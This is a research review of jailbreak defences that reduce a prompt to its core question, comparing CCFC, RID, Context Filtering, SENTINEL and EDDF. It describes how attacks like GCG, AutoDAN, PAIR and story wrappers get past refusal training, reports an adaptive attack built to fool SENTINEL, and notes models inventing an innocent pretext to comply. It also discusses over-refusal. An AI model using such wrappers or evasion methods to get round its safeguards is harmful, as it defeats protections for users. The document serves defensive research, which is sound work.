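# Jailbreak defences that extract the core question and run it alongside the full prompt

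## Jailbreak prompts, refusals and two kinds of error

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to answer a request it would normally refuse. The companies behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini train their models to refuse requests for help with fraud, weapons or break-ins. The models do this fairly reliably when a user asks plainly, but less reliably when the same request is placed inside other text, such as a story or a role for the model to play. Some recent defences try to remove this surrounding text by reducing everything the user sent (the full prompt) to a short statement of what the user is asking for (the core question). They then run the protected model, or target model, on the core question separately from the full prompt, and use the result to help decide what to show the user.

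### Why a wrapper works

A language model first learns to continue text by training on a very large and varied collection of it. Its developers then train it to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, traced jailbreaks to two weaknesses in this process. The first, competing objectives, arises because the model is trained to follow instructions and write fluently as well as to be safe. An attacker can therefore write a prompt in which following a harmless-looking instruction makes a refusal unlikely. The second, mismatched generalisation, arises because the general training covers far more kinds of text than the safety training does. A model may therefore understand a request in an unusual form, such as an encoding, without having learned to refuse it in that form. Attacks based on these two weaknesses got answers from GPT-4 and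 Claude v1.3 on more than 96% of the harmful prompts tried, including all 32 adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing.

Refusal training teaches a model either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on what the user seems to intend, as Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI explain in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. They give two prompts that ask for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge remotely. OpenAI's o3 model answered in full when the request read like an engineering exercise, and refused when the wording was slightly more suggestive of harm.

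Kim and Harris (2025), in *Context Misleads LLMs*, write a jailbreak prompt as three pieces of text joined end to end:

context before + request + context after

The request is what the attacker wants answered, and the context on either side of it is the wrapper. The target model refuses the request alone but answers it inside the wrapper. *CCFC* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the attacker's task in much the same terms, as keeping the request fixed and searching for the wrapper that makes a forbidden answer most probable. It reports results for two small open models from 2023, tested without defences. Vicuna refused 92% of plain harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection, and Llama 2 refused all of them. With a wrapper from DeepInception, an attack that sets the request inside a story, Vicuna refused none and Llama 2 refused 90%.

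Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, paired each harmful request with a harmless one of the same topic and form, and compared the model's internal activity on the two, with and without a role-play wrapper. Under a successful wrapper, the difference between harmful and harmless stayed strong at the words of the request but faded at the point where the answer begins. When the researchers edited the activity at that point to reverse the change, refusals came back. Role-play wrappers therefore seem to weaken the link between detecting harm and refusing, more than they hide the harm from the model. This is encouraging for a defence that removes the wrapper and asks again.

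Findings about role-play may not apply to every attack, though. *HARC* (2026) reports that an older role-play prompt known as DAN suppressed the model's internal signal for refusal but not its signal for harm, whereas a method that disguises requests as code suppressed both. With DAN, both signals were strong again once the model was writing its answer, but by then it was too late for it to refuse. This is a reason to inspect finished answers as well as prompts.

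Nor does every model refuse the bare request. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, studied open reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. After further training on harmless reasoning tasks, several of these models supplied an innocent context of their own. Asked about stealing customers' card details, a model might suppose that the user was a security professional testing defences, and comply. Removing the user's wrapper does nothing about a wrapper that the model writes for itself. (A small amount of safety reasoning in the training data was enough to prevent it.)

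### The attacks that recur in tests

Researchers mostly test these defences against the same few attacks. GCG adds a string of tokens, or word fragments, to the end of a harmful request and keeps swapping them, guided by calculations on the model's internals, until the model is likely to start its answer agreeably. AutoDAN evolves whole prompts with a genetic algorithm, which recombines and varies the candidates that do best. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the prompt repeatedly, based on the target model's replies. DeepInception puts the request inside layers of fiction, and ReNeLLM nests it inside another scenario.

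The three-piece formula fits GCG well, since a GCG suffix is just context after the core question. It fits the other jailbreaks more loosely. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *DOUBTPROBE* that many jailbreaks keep the harmful goal but reorganise the information needed to express it, sometimes scattering it over pieces of code or separate steps that the model puts together as it answers. When the information is scattered this way, no single sentence states the request, so whatever derives the core question has to compose it.

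### Defending a model without retraining it

Inference means running a model after it has been trained. An inference-time defence works on the model's input or output text without changing the model.

A model can instead be trained to resist jailbreaks. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) took harmful prompts that a model refused when plain but answered when wrapped in a jailbreak, and trained the model to respond to the wrapped version as it had to the plain one. On ClearHarm, a set of harmful requests, this cut the success rate of jailbreaks against Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%. It also made the model a good deal less willing to answer harmless prompts that look harmful, although the researchers expect that suitable training examples would correct this. In passing, they call it impractical to "unwrap" arbitrary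 harmful prompts, which is what defences built on the core question try to do when a prompt arrives.

CCFC, short for Core & Core-Full-Core, is the clearest example of this kind of defence. Its extractor, a language model given a few worked examples, reduces the full prompt to a one-line core question. The target model then produces two answers. In the core track, it receives only the core question, so it answers the request without the wrapper. Hu and colleagues call this distraction elimination. In the core-full-core track, it receives the core question, the full prompt, and the core question again. This is meant to provide pattern disruption, on the theory that an attack tuned to one arrangement of text may stop working in another. A check then screens both answers for refusals and harmful content. The user receives the core-full-core answer if both pass, and a stock refusal otherwise.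 CCFC doesn't require retraining or access to the target model's internals.

### Counting the errors

A defence can fail by releasing a harmful answer or by refusing a legitimate request. Researchers call the second error false refusal or over-refusal. A system can easily avoid either error by making the other, since one that refuses every request never releases a harmful answer. Dave Willner, who led OpenAI's trust and safety team in 2022 and 2023, told Reuters (2025) that chatbots' built-in defences against fraud often make both errors.

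The usual measure of harmful release is the attack success rate, the share of attack prompts that get an answer counted as harmful or, in many papers, merely as not refused. The looser version needs only a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". An answer that contains one counts as a refusal, and any other answer counts as a successful attack. Hu and colleagues measure CCFC this way. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) describes one such judge in full, with 30 phrases and a minimum answer length of ten characters. This method is free and gives the same result every time, but it misses refusals in unusual words and counts answers that comply as refusals if they contain a listed phrase. In a comparison on 100 prompts and responses, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) found a false positive rate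 of 23% for the judge that came with GCG, whose phrase list Hu and colleagues use.

A second language model can instead read the answers and label each one safe or unsafe. Kim and Harris applied both kinds of judge to the same attacks, with 50 prompts per attack, and the two judges gave very different results for undefended Vicuna.

| Attack on undefended Vicuna (Kim and Harris) | Success by refusal phrases | Success by model judge |
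|---|---|---|
| GCG | 98% | 76% |
| AutoDAN | 88% | 100% |
| PAIR | 88% | 48% |
| DeepInception | 100% | 56% |
| ReNeLLM | 100% | 26% |

The gap is widest for ReNeLLM, but it is also wide for DeepInception. A likely reason is that a model can continue a story without refusing and still write nothing useful to an attacker.

The labels in the model judge's column can also be wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared several widely used judges with human labels on 6,642 outputs from attacks and found them, on average, only slightly better than chance. One automatic judge had already flagged all 6,642 outputs, but people considered only 1,437 of them harmful. The study is therefore good evidence that judges inflate attack success rates, but it cannot show how many harmful answers they miss. The number of missed answers matters a great deal for a defence like CCFC, whose own harm check is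 a classifier that labels answers safe or unsafe.

To measure how much a defence harms legitimate users, researchers mostly score the quality of answers to ordinary instructions. Hu and colleagues use 500 instructions from Just-Eval, which rates answers for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement. Kim and Harris use 100 harmless prompts from AlpacaEval and report a win rate, which is how often the model's answer beats one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. They also multiply the win rate by one minus the attack success rate, so that a defence that refuses everything scores close to zero.

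Models seldom refuse ordinary instructions, and separate test sets cover borderline prompts, which are legitimate requests that resemble harmful ones. *OR-Bench* (2024), one of these sets, warns that refusal is a "false binary", because a model can often give a useful answer that leaves out the harmful part. A system that either releases an answer whole or replaces it with a stock refusal cannot remove only the harmful part once the answers are written.

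### Four requests

Consider what a defence of this kind would do with each of the following.

(a) A user asks for a phishing email, a message that tricks people into giving up money or passwords, as part of a play.

(b) A trainer at a bank asks for the same email, for an exercise that teaches staff to recognise fraud.

(c) A user writes "Summarise the report below" and pastes in the report.

(d) A programmer asks how to kill a child process, that is, how to stop a program that another program has started.

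Request (d) is harmless and already short, but the target model or the harm check may react to "kill" and "child" and miss that "process" changes their meaning, or the extractor may drop "process". The core question in (c) makes no sense without the report, so a model given only that question can ask for the missing text or make something up, but it cannot complete the task.

Requests (a) and (b) are harder because they share the same core question, which is to write a phishing email. Both contexts occur in practice. Reuters tested six major chatbots in 2025 and found that they mostly refused when the user plainly meant to defraud older people, but that mild coaxing or a simple pretext, such as claiming to be a novelist or a researcher, could get all of them to help. ChatGPT and Meta AI refused one request framed as help for a novelist and granted it minutes later in a new session, while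 Claude and Gemini refused it each time. The bank trainer's request is also realistic. Proofpoint, a security firm, told Reuters that its clients had sent their own employees millions of test scam emails in the previous year, and that 5.8% of them had worked.

Context can change how a model should respond to a request. Kim and Harris cite a study in which about 45% of tweets first labelled abusive were relabelled once context was considered, and they accept that a question about explosives may be innocent in a chemistry class. They still filter context out because the user supplies it and can make it up. Inventing context takes little effort. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) told four models that they were doing authorised penetration testing, the legitimate practice of attacking a system to find its flaws, and recorded no refusals in 400 trials.

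Models that do take context into account do so inconsistently. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 115 tasks, each with a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version. Models that looked safe on average often failed on at least one version of a task, and rewording the ambiguous version without changing its meaning could change a model's answer from safe to unsafe.

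Yuan and colleagues propose judging the answer instead of the intent, but this does not separate (a) from (b) either, since an email convincing enough to test the bank's staff is also convincing enough to defraud them. A defence that looks only at the core question has to treat the two requests alike, so it will either refuse the trainer or write the email for anyone who asks. A defence that also reads the context can tell them apart only by taking the user's word, and a fraudster can give the same explanation as the trainer.

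## What the core question is and how it is extracted

The core question is what Hu and colleagues call the "essential informational need" behind a request, without the surrounding text. For requests (a) and (b) above, the core question is "Write a phishing email".

*Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) similarly separates a prompt's goal from its framing. In one example with a harmless goal, a user wants to know how to keep other people from pirating their work. The user asks for this as material for a film script in one version of the prompt, and as a forum post for a documentary drama in another. The example shows that a fictional frame is not in itself a sign of harm. Both versions have the same core question, so a good extractor should return much the same text whichever frame the user picks.

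A defence can derive from a prompt other short texts that look like a core question but serve a different purpose. For request (a), they might read as follows:

| Type of text | What it might be for request (a) |
|---|---|
| Core question | Write a phishing email. |
| Summary | The user is writing a play and needs a phishing email for one scene. |
| Paraphrase | I'm working on a stage play. Please draft the scam message that one of my characters sends. |
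| Harm label | Unsafe |
| Attack essence | Uses a fictional setting to make the request seem innocent. |

An ordinary summary covers the whole prompt, so it keeps any fictional framing, such as a play. A summary centred on the user's query comes closer to a core question, and *Summary the Savior* (Rahman and Harris, 2025) builds a defence on such summaries and harmful keywords. A paraphrase may break an attack that depends on exact tokens because it changes the wording, but it also keeps the fictional framing.

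A harm label classifies a request without restating it, so it gives the target model no question to answer. *Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak* (2025) includes a "User Intent Analyzer" that produces this kind of label. It reads the whole conversation, reasons about what the user really wants, and refuses if the intent seems malicious. It takes several votes, and if neither verdict leads by at least two, it re-evaluates the prompt along with the competing arguments.

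### Attack essences

An attack essence describes how a prompt is meant to get past the model's safety training. *Beyond Surface-Level Patterns* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term, along with a defence called EDDF that is built around a database of these descriptions. To fill the database, a language model lists the strategies in each known jailbreak, such as assigning a role or encoding the text, and condenses them into 150 characters or fewer. The model then runs several checks on the result, one of which rejects any essence that describes the harmful action itself, which a core question would keep.

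EDDF writes an essence for each new prompt in the same way and retrieves up to five known jailbreaks with similar essences. A model then receives the prompt with these examples and classifies it as harmful or harmless. For "How can I kill a Python process?", which is almost the same as request (d), the essence was "a straightforward, neutral-toned question" about ending a process.

A strategy similar to a stored one is poor evidence that a prompt is harmful. When Xiang and colleagues dropped the final judgement and refused any prompt whose essence closely matched a stored one, 35.41% of attacks succeeded and the system refused 36.29% of legitimate prompts. With the final judgement, the figures were 5.71% and 2.18%. The legitimate prompts were hard cases, either questions that only sound dangerous or ordinary instructions disguised with jailbreak techniques.

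In that last step, the model has to work out what the user wants to ask, decoding it if necessary, and judge that question regardless of its framing. EDDF therefore identifies something like a core question, but only during a model's reasoning, and the target model never answers it separately. The defence also depends heavily on how well the model reasons. When the small Llama 3.1 8B replaced Qwen-Plus, attack success rose to 25.93% and false refusals to 17.17%.

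### CCFC's extractor

There are four main ways to obtain a core question. A defence can show a language model a few examples and have it write the question, train a model for the task, delete words from the prompt until the request remains, or look for the request in the target model's own answer. CCFC takes the few-examples approach, known as few-shot prompting:

core question = π(full prompt | examples)

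Hu and colleagues call π the "target policy", which seems to mean that the target model extracts the core question itself. Each example pairs a jailbreak prompt with its core question.

When they present this formula, they call the outputs in the examples "benign core questions", but the instruction in their appendix is for extracting harmful ones. It describes the extractor as a tool for finding the "core harmful intent" of a prompt, lists things to ignore (role play, formatting requests, phrases such as "step by step"), and specifies a single line of output containing the "core harmful question". All three examples that follow are harmful. In one, the extractor removes a professional role, and in another, a string of random characters. The remaining example describes an imaginary world where everyday words stand for harmful ones. The request never appears in plain form, so the extractor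 has to put the real meanings back, which it could not do by deleting words.

The instruction does not cover prompts that contain no harmful request. By contrast, the instruction in *Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak* includes a warning that innocent requests can also contain jailbreak patterns, and under EDDF's instruction for new prompts, the model need not assume that a prompt is harmful or harmless. Hu and colleagues do not report what their extractor returns for innocent prompts. They report good answers to harmless instructions, but only from the core-full-core track, where the target model still sees the full prompt and can answer well even if the extraction is poor.

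Here is what the instruction would probably produce for the four requests:

(a) "How to write a phishing email?" The play is the kind of context that the extractor should ignore.

The most direct and concise version of a "harmful request" leaves out the trainer's reason, even though that reason is neither role play nor formatting.

When a prompt asks for a summary of a report it contains, the extractor will at best return "How to summarise the report below?" without the report. If the report is about bank fraud, an extractor looking for a harmful question might instead return "How to commit bank fraud?", which the target model would refuse.

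In example (d), the extracted question should be "How to kill a child process?" An extraction instruction that presumes harm makes a model more likely to read "kill" and "child" as the point of the question. A capable model would be unlikely to make that mistake, but Vicuna or Llama 2 might.

Hu and colleagues also give two example attacks. In the one with a GCG suffix, the extractor drops the suffix and returns a plain harmful question, and the target model refuses in both tracks. The other presents a hacking request as part of a video game. The extractor wrongly keeps this frame, returning a question about making a tutorial "in a fictional video game scenario", even though it was instructed to ignore role play. It also keeps the attacker's milder wording. The prompt contained references to both hacking into government databases and accessing classified data, and the extractor used "access".

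The target model did not refuse this core question. In the core track it gave harmless general advice on planning a tutorial. In the core-full-core track it began to list actual steps, and only the harm check stopped the user from seeing that answer. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that extraction may struggle with highly sophisticated attacks that blend malicious intent into a coherent context, but this attack was fairly simple, a single paragraph that stated the harmful request outright.

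### Trained extractors

An extractor trained on many examples might be more reliable than one shown only three. Kim and Harris's Context Filtering model is one trained extractor. Another is Pan, Lu and colleagues' Guardrail Advisor, from *A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense* (2026). The paper also shows how much an extractor improves when it has information about attacks.

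Pan and colleagues combined 100 jailbreak templates with 50 harmful questions and tested the 5,000 prompts on seven models. They labelled each prompt with 37 features, such as the number of task steps or the use of a positive character, and used the results to learn a causal graph, a map of which features seem to cause which kinds of response. They then trained two extractors from the same 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the same pairs of prompts and plain intents. One extractor receives only the prompt, while the other, called the Guardrail Advisor, also receives the causal graph.

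The extractors were scored with ROUGE, which measures how much the wording of their output overlaps with that of the original harmful question, here on a scale from 0 to 100. The plain extractor averaged 16.23 and the informed one 21.67. Both scores are low, although a correct restatement in different words would also score low on ROUGE.

The one printed example makes the advantage harder to interpret. Its prompt is an instruction to act as a "repeater", with a political statement about abolishing national borders slipped in. The plain extractor gave the intent as achieving global unity by abolishing borders. The informed extractor gave it as reinforcing a viewpoint by repetition, then quoted the whole statement. The second output is more complete and includes what the user wanted the model to do. But it mixes a core question with an attack essence, and copying a long passage word for word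 is also likely to raise a ROUGE score.

With the Guardrail Advisor in place, attacks that Pan and colleagues had strengthened succeeded only 5% of the time on their own data and 0.13% of the time on StrongREJECT, a public set of harmful requests. However, they compare the two extractors only by overlap in wording, so it is unclear how much of this protection comes from the causal graph.

### Deleting words instead of writing new ones

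A model that writes a core question can make mistakes that a model that only deletes words cannot. Li, Ahn and colleagues (2025) found this in *SecurityLingua* when they used large models to build a training set of 221,000 pairs of long and short prompts, by expanding short prompts and condensing long ones. The models often changed the original wording and sometimes invented content. GPT-4o also refused to condense more than 73.7% of the malicious prompts, so the researchers had to use less restrictive models for these. CCFC may face the same difficulty, since a target model that refuses harmful requests may also refuse to restate them, leaving the defence without a core question to run.

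The extractor that Li and colleagues trained on these data estimates the probability that each word in the prompt belongs to the user's intention and keeps the words that score above 0.5. It cannot add words, so everything in the result comes from the user. It is also quick, because the model processes the prompt once and generates no text.

Deletion may leave a question that does not make sense on its own. From a role-play prompt about trading in forbidden goods, this method extracted "devise a theoretical plan for selling these illegal goods online". The word "these" no longer refers to anything, and "theoretical", which is part of the attacker's excuse, is still there. Deletion also cannot recover a request that the prompt gives only in code or in scattered pieces.

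### Finding the request in the model's own answer

If a jailbreak works, the target model's answer reflects the underlying request, however well the wrapper hides it in the prompt. *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation* (2024) uses a second model to infer, from that answer, a prompt that could have produced it. The defence then checks whether the target model refuses the inferred prompt. The attacker does not write the answer, so the inferred prompt should contain little of the wrapper.

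*Reactivating Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence called SENTINEL, which looks for the parts of the prompt that the answer responds to and measures how harmful those parts look to the target model. It runs a six-step check every ten tokens while the model is still writing, up to ten times.

1. SENTINEL divides the prompt and the answer so far into overlapping windows of 5, 10 and 15 tokens. It represents each window by averaging the target model's internal activity over its tokens, which gives a list of numbers that reflects the window's meaning.

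2. It gives every window a weight. The weights on the prompt's windows (p) add up to 1, as do those on the answer's windows (q), and SENTINEL adjusts them to make this cost as small as possible:

cost = Σ pᵢqⱼ d(i, j) − α [Σ pᵢpₖ d(i, k) + Σ qⱼqₗ d(j, l)]

Here d is the squared distance between two windows, so windows with similar meanings have a small d. The first sum compares prompt windows (i) with answer windows (j), and it is small when the most heavily weighted windows match. Minimizing this sum alone would put all the weight on the single closest pair. The two sums in brackets measure how varied the chosen windows are within the prompt and within the answer (each equals twice the variance), and subtracting them spreads the weight over more of the request. The constant α sets the balance, and 0.25 worked best.

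3. Each token gets a score between 0 and 1, the average of the scaled weights of all the windows that contain it. In request (b), the words "phishing email" should score high, because the answer is a phishing email. The trainer's explanation should score low, because nothing in the email corresponds to it.

4. SENTINEL joins the prompt and the answer and makes five cut-down versions of the combined text, each with a stricter minimum score for keeping a token. It then keeps two versions that differ strongly from each other. Using more than one version reduces the risk that a single badly chosen cut-off removes too much or too little.

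5. It runs the target model on these two versions and measures how far the model's internal activity points along the refusal direction. This direction is the average difference between the model's activity on harmful prompts and on harmless ones, and a high value means that the model internally registers the text as harmful.

6. It averages the two values and compares the result with a threshold, set two standard deviations above the average for a collection of harmless prompts. About 97.5% of harmless prompts should fall below it. If the value is above the threshold, SENTINEL stops the answer and adds a refusal.

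Unlike CCFC, SENTINEL needs access to the target model's internals, so only someone who runs the model can use it. In tests with seven attacks on four open models, no attack had a success rate above 7.33% against SENTINEL. One of the seven, DSA, splits the harmful request into fragments that the model must reassemble. SENTINEL reduced DSA's success rate from 12–17% to 2–5%. Chen and colleagues explain that the answer reveals the intent even when the prompt does not.

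They also compared SENTINEL with Intention Analysis, an earlier defence that asks the target model to state the intention behind a prompt, either in the same pass as its answer or in a separate pass beforehand. The table gives attack success rates for Llama 3.1 8B. The attacks include GPTFuzz, which varies known jailbreak templates, and RADICAL, which mixes a harmful request with harmless ones.

| Attack | Intention Analysis, one pass | Intention Analysis, two passes | SENTINEL |
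|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 4.67% | 1.00% | 2.33% |
| PAIR | 19.67% | 5.00% | 3.67% |
| AutoDAN | 18.33% | 9.33% | 0.33% |
| GPTFuzz | 15.33% | 8.67% | 0.67% |
| RADICAL | 12.67% | 10.33% | 6.33% |

Asking for the intention in a separate pass worked well against GCG, whose wrapper is a short suffix. It did worse against AutoDAN and GPTFuzz, whose long wrappers contain their own instructions. In one example from Chen and colleagues, the model stated the intention and then wrote the harmful text in the same first pass. CCFC's extractor also reads the full prompt, so a wrapper that can override a request to state the intention might also override a request to extract the core question.

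### How well SENTINEL finds the request

Chen and colleagues measure extraction accuracy with an intent preservation score. They mark which tokens of a jailbreak prompt belong to the original harmful request, then compute how often one of these tokens scores higher than a token from the wrapper. A score of 1 means that every token of the request ranks above every other token, and random scoring gives 0.5. SENTINEL scored close to 1 on GCG and AutoDAN. On GPTFuzz it averaged about 0.9 with Llama 2 but only 0.75 with Vicuna, which tended to follow the role-play and neglect the specific request, so its answers contained little that could be matched to the request.

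Two of SENTINEL's printed examples show what the extracted text looks like. In a GCG prompt asking for an article that makes a hateful claim, the words of the claim scored high, but "persuasive article arguing" scored close to zero, as did the suffix, so the extracted text omitted the task. This doesn't matter if the text is used only to measure harm, but the text would make a poor core question for the target model to answer. In an AutoDAN prompt, the highest-scoring word was "how", from an agreeable opening phrase that the attacker had told the model to use. The model began its response with that phrase, and the matching detected it.

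Refusals were more likely when extraction was better. Chen and colleagues compared SENTINEL's token scores with random ones on Vicuna and Llama 2, measuring how likely each model was to produce a refusal phrase. Refusal was highly likely for most jailbreak prompts with SENTINEL's scores, whereas with random scores the models often treated jailbreaks as harmless. This shows that finding the request matters. It is weaker evidence of how accurate the extraction has to be, because random deletion also turns a request into nonsense.

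They then examined where the prompts fall in the target model's internal activity. Plain harmful and plain harmless prompts form two well-separated groups. Jailbreak prompts form a third group far from both, which may explain why safety training fails to cover them. The text SENTINEL extracted from jailbreak prompts fell mostly among the harmful prompts, and the text it extracted from borderline prompts fell mostly among the harmless ones.

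This is some of the most direct evidence that removing a wrapper can restore a model's recognition of harm. It also fits Chowdhury and colleagues' finding that, in role-play, the model still registered the harm at the words of the request. But SENTINEL's extracts include words from the answer as well as the prompt, so some of the shift may come from harmful text the model has already begun to write. A core question taken from the prompt alone would not contain that text.

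### An attack aimed at the extraction

An attacker could try to mislead SENTINEL's matching. Chen and colleagues tested this with a white-box adaptive attack, in which the attacker can see the target model's internals and knows how the defence works. The attack adds 20 adjustable positions to the end of a jailbreak prompt and tunes them to make the model comply while also reversing SENTINEL's ranking, so that the tokens of the harmful request score lower than those of the wrapper.

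They tried two versions of the first goal on Vicuna-7B, each starting from GCG, AutoDAN and GPTFuzz prompts. In one version, the attack only pushes the model towards an agreeable opening. This misled the extraction, and the intent preservation score fell to between 0.14 and 0.32, well below chance. But the model often went off topic or wrote gibberish, and at most 6.67% of the attacks succeeded. In the other version, the attack also pushes the model to name the harmful task in its opening. The answers stayed on topic, but the intent preservation score rose to at least 0.95, and at most 5.33% of the attacks succeeded.

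An answer that is useful to the attacker has to be about the request, which gives SENTINEL something to match. However, the test covers only part of the defence. The attack is designed to disturb the ranking of tokens, not to lower the value along the refusal direction, which finally decides whether SENTINEL stops the answer. An attacker with the same access could target that value directly, perhaps by finding text that stays on topic without registering as harmful.

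## Answering the core question alone

The argument for distraction elimination, the idea behind CCFC's core track, makes four assumptions:

1. The target model refuses the harmful request when it stands alone.
2. The extractor recovers that request from the full prompt.
3. The harm is visible in the recovered request.
4. A legitimate user loses little when the rest of the prompt disappears.

If the first three hold, the defence should stop an attack whatever its wrapper contains, even if the wrapper is new. Hu and colleagues report results only for CCFC's two tracks together, so their results don't show how well the core track would do alone. Two other defences, RID and Context Filtering, give better evidence because they have the target model answer only the extracted request, without the rest of the prompt.

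### Irrelevant context in question answering

The idea of answering the core question alone comes from research on ordinary mistakes. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023), Shi, Chen and colleagues added irrelevant information to school arithmetic problems and found that models solved far fewer of them. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant information helped.

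Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023), in *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, removed the information instead. They blame the attention mechanism, the part of a language model that weighs earlier words when it predicts the next one, because it gives some weight to much of the prompt, relevant or not. In their example, a user asks where Sam Liccardo, the mayor of San Jose, was born. Three models answered Sunnyvale when the prompt opened with a few sentences about Sunnyvale, and Saratoga when it opened with sentences about Saratoga.

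Their method has two steps:

rewritten prompt = LLM(extraction instruction + full prompt)

answer = LLM(rewritten prompt)

The model first rewrites the prompt to remove irrelevant or opinionated text, then answers the rewritten version without seeing the original. Weston and Sukhbaatar tested this with Llama 2 70B on 200 trivia prompts in which the user also offered an opinion about the answer, often a wrong one. The model answered 62.8% correctly from the original prompts and 80.3% after rewriting them. It scored 82.0% on the same questions without opinions, so rewriting recovered most of the loss. On arithmetic problems that included an irrelevant sentence on the same topic, rewriting raised accuracy from 51.7% to 61.3%.

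In another version, the model saw both the original prompt and the rewritten one, and its accuracy on the trivia questions fell to 74.5%. The opinions in the original prompt still influenced the model, which is a good reason to run the core question separately.

Irrelevant context still distracts newer models. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that they were significantly sensitive to it in controlled arithmetic problems. The size of the effect varies greatly between models. *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) planted unrelated tasks in prompts and instructed the model to put them first. When the planted task was simple arithmetic, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 89.2% to below 1%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell from 99.0% to 89.9%.

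Jailbreaks only partly resemble these cases. An arithmetic problem has one right answer, and a sentence about someone's books cannot change it. But people may reasonably disagree about whether context matters in a request for a phishing email, since the bank trainer's explanation in request (b) is a real reason to help.

### From irrelevant context to jailbreaks

*Unraveling the Mystery* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the same two steps to jailbreaks in a defence called RID (Real Intentions Defense). The first two sentences of RID's extraction prompt match System 2 Attention's word for word, including the instruction to extract "the part that is unbiased and not their opinion". The explanations around the two prompts are also very similar. RID's prompt almost certainly comes from System 2 Attention, although the paper does not cite it.

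This origin explains why the prompt tells the model to remove opinions and bias but does not mention harm, role play or deception. Unlike CCFC's extraction prompt, it isn't written on the assumption that the user wants something harmful. Li and colleagues made one important change. System 2 Attention has the model output both the useful context and the question, while RID has it output only the question. For request (c), System 2 Attention should therefore copy the report along with the instruction to summarise it, whereas RID would probably drop the report.

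RID processes a prompt in three stages.

1. *Hard deletion* removes some tokens from the user's prompt. RID places the extraction prompt in front of the user's text and computes

   L = −log p(label | extraction prompt + user's prompt)

The label is the fixed phrase that should introduce the extracted question, so L is small when the model is likely to begin its output with that phrase. The gradient of L for a token estimates how much L would change if that token had slightly more or less weight. RID uses the gradients to choose a few tokens to delete, recomputes the gradients on the shorter text, and repeats. In the printed example, three rounds of three deletions shorten a 69-token text to 60 tokens.

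2. In *soft extraction*, the target model reads the extraction prompt and the shortened text, and writes the question.

3. The target model answers this question along with a *security prompt*, which tells it to follow security policy and avoid unsafe topics.

The deletion stage assumes that tokens with small gradients contribute little to the meaning. But the printed algorithm deletes the tokens with the most negative gradients, and a strongly negative gradient indicates a large effect. L also measures only whether the model starts with the right label, so the question after the label could still be wrong. Li and colleagues recommend deleting between 1% and 15% of the tokens, because heavier deletion led to unrelated answers. Unlike the other two stages, this one needs access to the model's internals.

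### An extractor that first judges the prompt

Kim and Harris trained a separate extractor for Context Filtering by fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 800 examples. They built most of these from only 20 harmful questions:

- 400 examples insert random tokens at some point in a harmful question, with 20 versions of each question. The correct output is the original question.
- 200 examples put each question into ten jailbreak templates written by people. The correct output is again the original question.
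- 200 examples are harmless prompts, which the extractor should return unchanged.

Before giving its output, the extractor writes a short explanation called an Internal Thought. For a question with random tokens, the explanation might be that the user is trying to hide a harmful intention in gibberish. Kim and Harris wrote the explanations for the random tokens and the harmless prompts themselves, and had ChatGPT write those for the templates. The extractor is instructed to return a benign prompt unchanged and to extract the request only from a malicious one, so it has to classify the prompt before it removes anything.

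Kim and Harris retrained the extractor without each component in turn and attacked Vicuna again. Removing the written explanations weakened the defence most, raising ReNeLLM's success rate from 42% to 96% and PAIR's from 24% to 70%. Removing the templates raised ReNeLLM's success rate to 66%. Removing the random tokens raised DeepInception's from 14% to 54%, which is surprising because DeepInception uses stories, not random text. Removing the harmless prompts made little difference to attack success, but Kim and Harris report no other measure for these versions, so their results do not show how much the harmless prompts protect legitimate users.

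With Context Filtering, generation took 1.57 times as long on Vicuna and 1.32 times as long on Llama 2. Kim and Harris measured this on harmless prompts. The extractor can stop once its explanation has identified a prompt as harmless, so prompts that need extraction may take longer. The extractor is ten times the size of the two models it was protecting. RID added 54.5% to the response time on Vicuna and 58.3% on Llama 2, averaged over ten queries.

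### How often the target model refuses the extracted request

Both defences greatly reduced attack success on Vicuna. The figures below count any answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack.

| Attack on Vicuna | No defence | RID without deletion | RID | Context Filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 98–100% | 8% | 4% | 10% |
| AutoDAN | 88% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| PAIR | 88% | 2% | 2% | 24% |
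| DeepInception | 100% | 2% | 0% | 14% |
| ReNeLLM | 100% | not tested | not tested | 42% |

On Llama 2, no attack succeeded against RID, and the most successful one against Context Filtering, PAIR, reached 10%.

RID surprisingly does better than Context Filtering on Vicuna, even though its extractor is an untrained 7-billion-parameter model with a borrowed prompt. The security prompt is a likely reason. Context Filtering passes on only the extracted request and relies on the target model to refuse it, whereas RID adds a reminder to be safe. A reminder alone is not enough, since in Li and colleagues' tests, Self-Reminder, which adds safety instructions around the full prompt, left GCG's success rate at 42% and DeepInception's at 100%. Removing the wrapper therefore clearly helps, but measuring how much of RID's success comes from extraction would require testing it without the security prompt.

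Context Filtering gives a cleaner test of distraction elimination. Its attack success rate depends on three quantities:

attack success = r × a + (1 − r) × b

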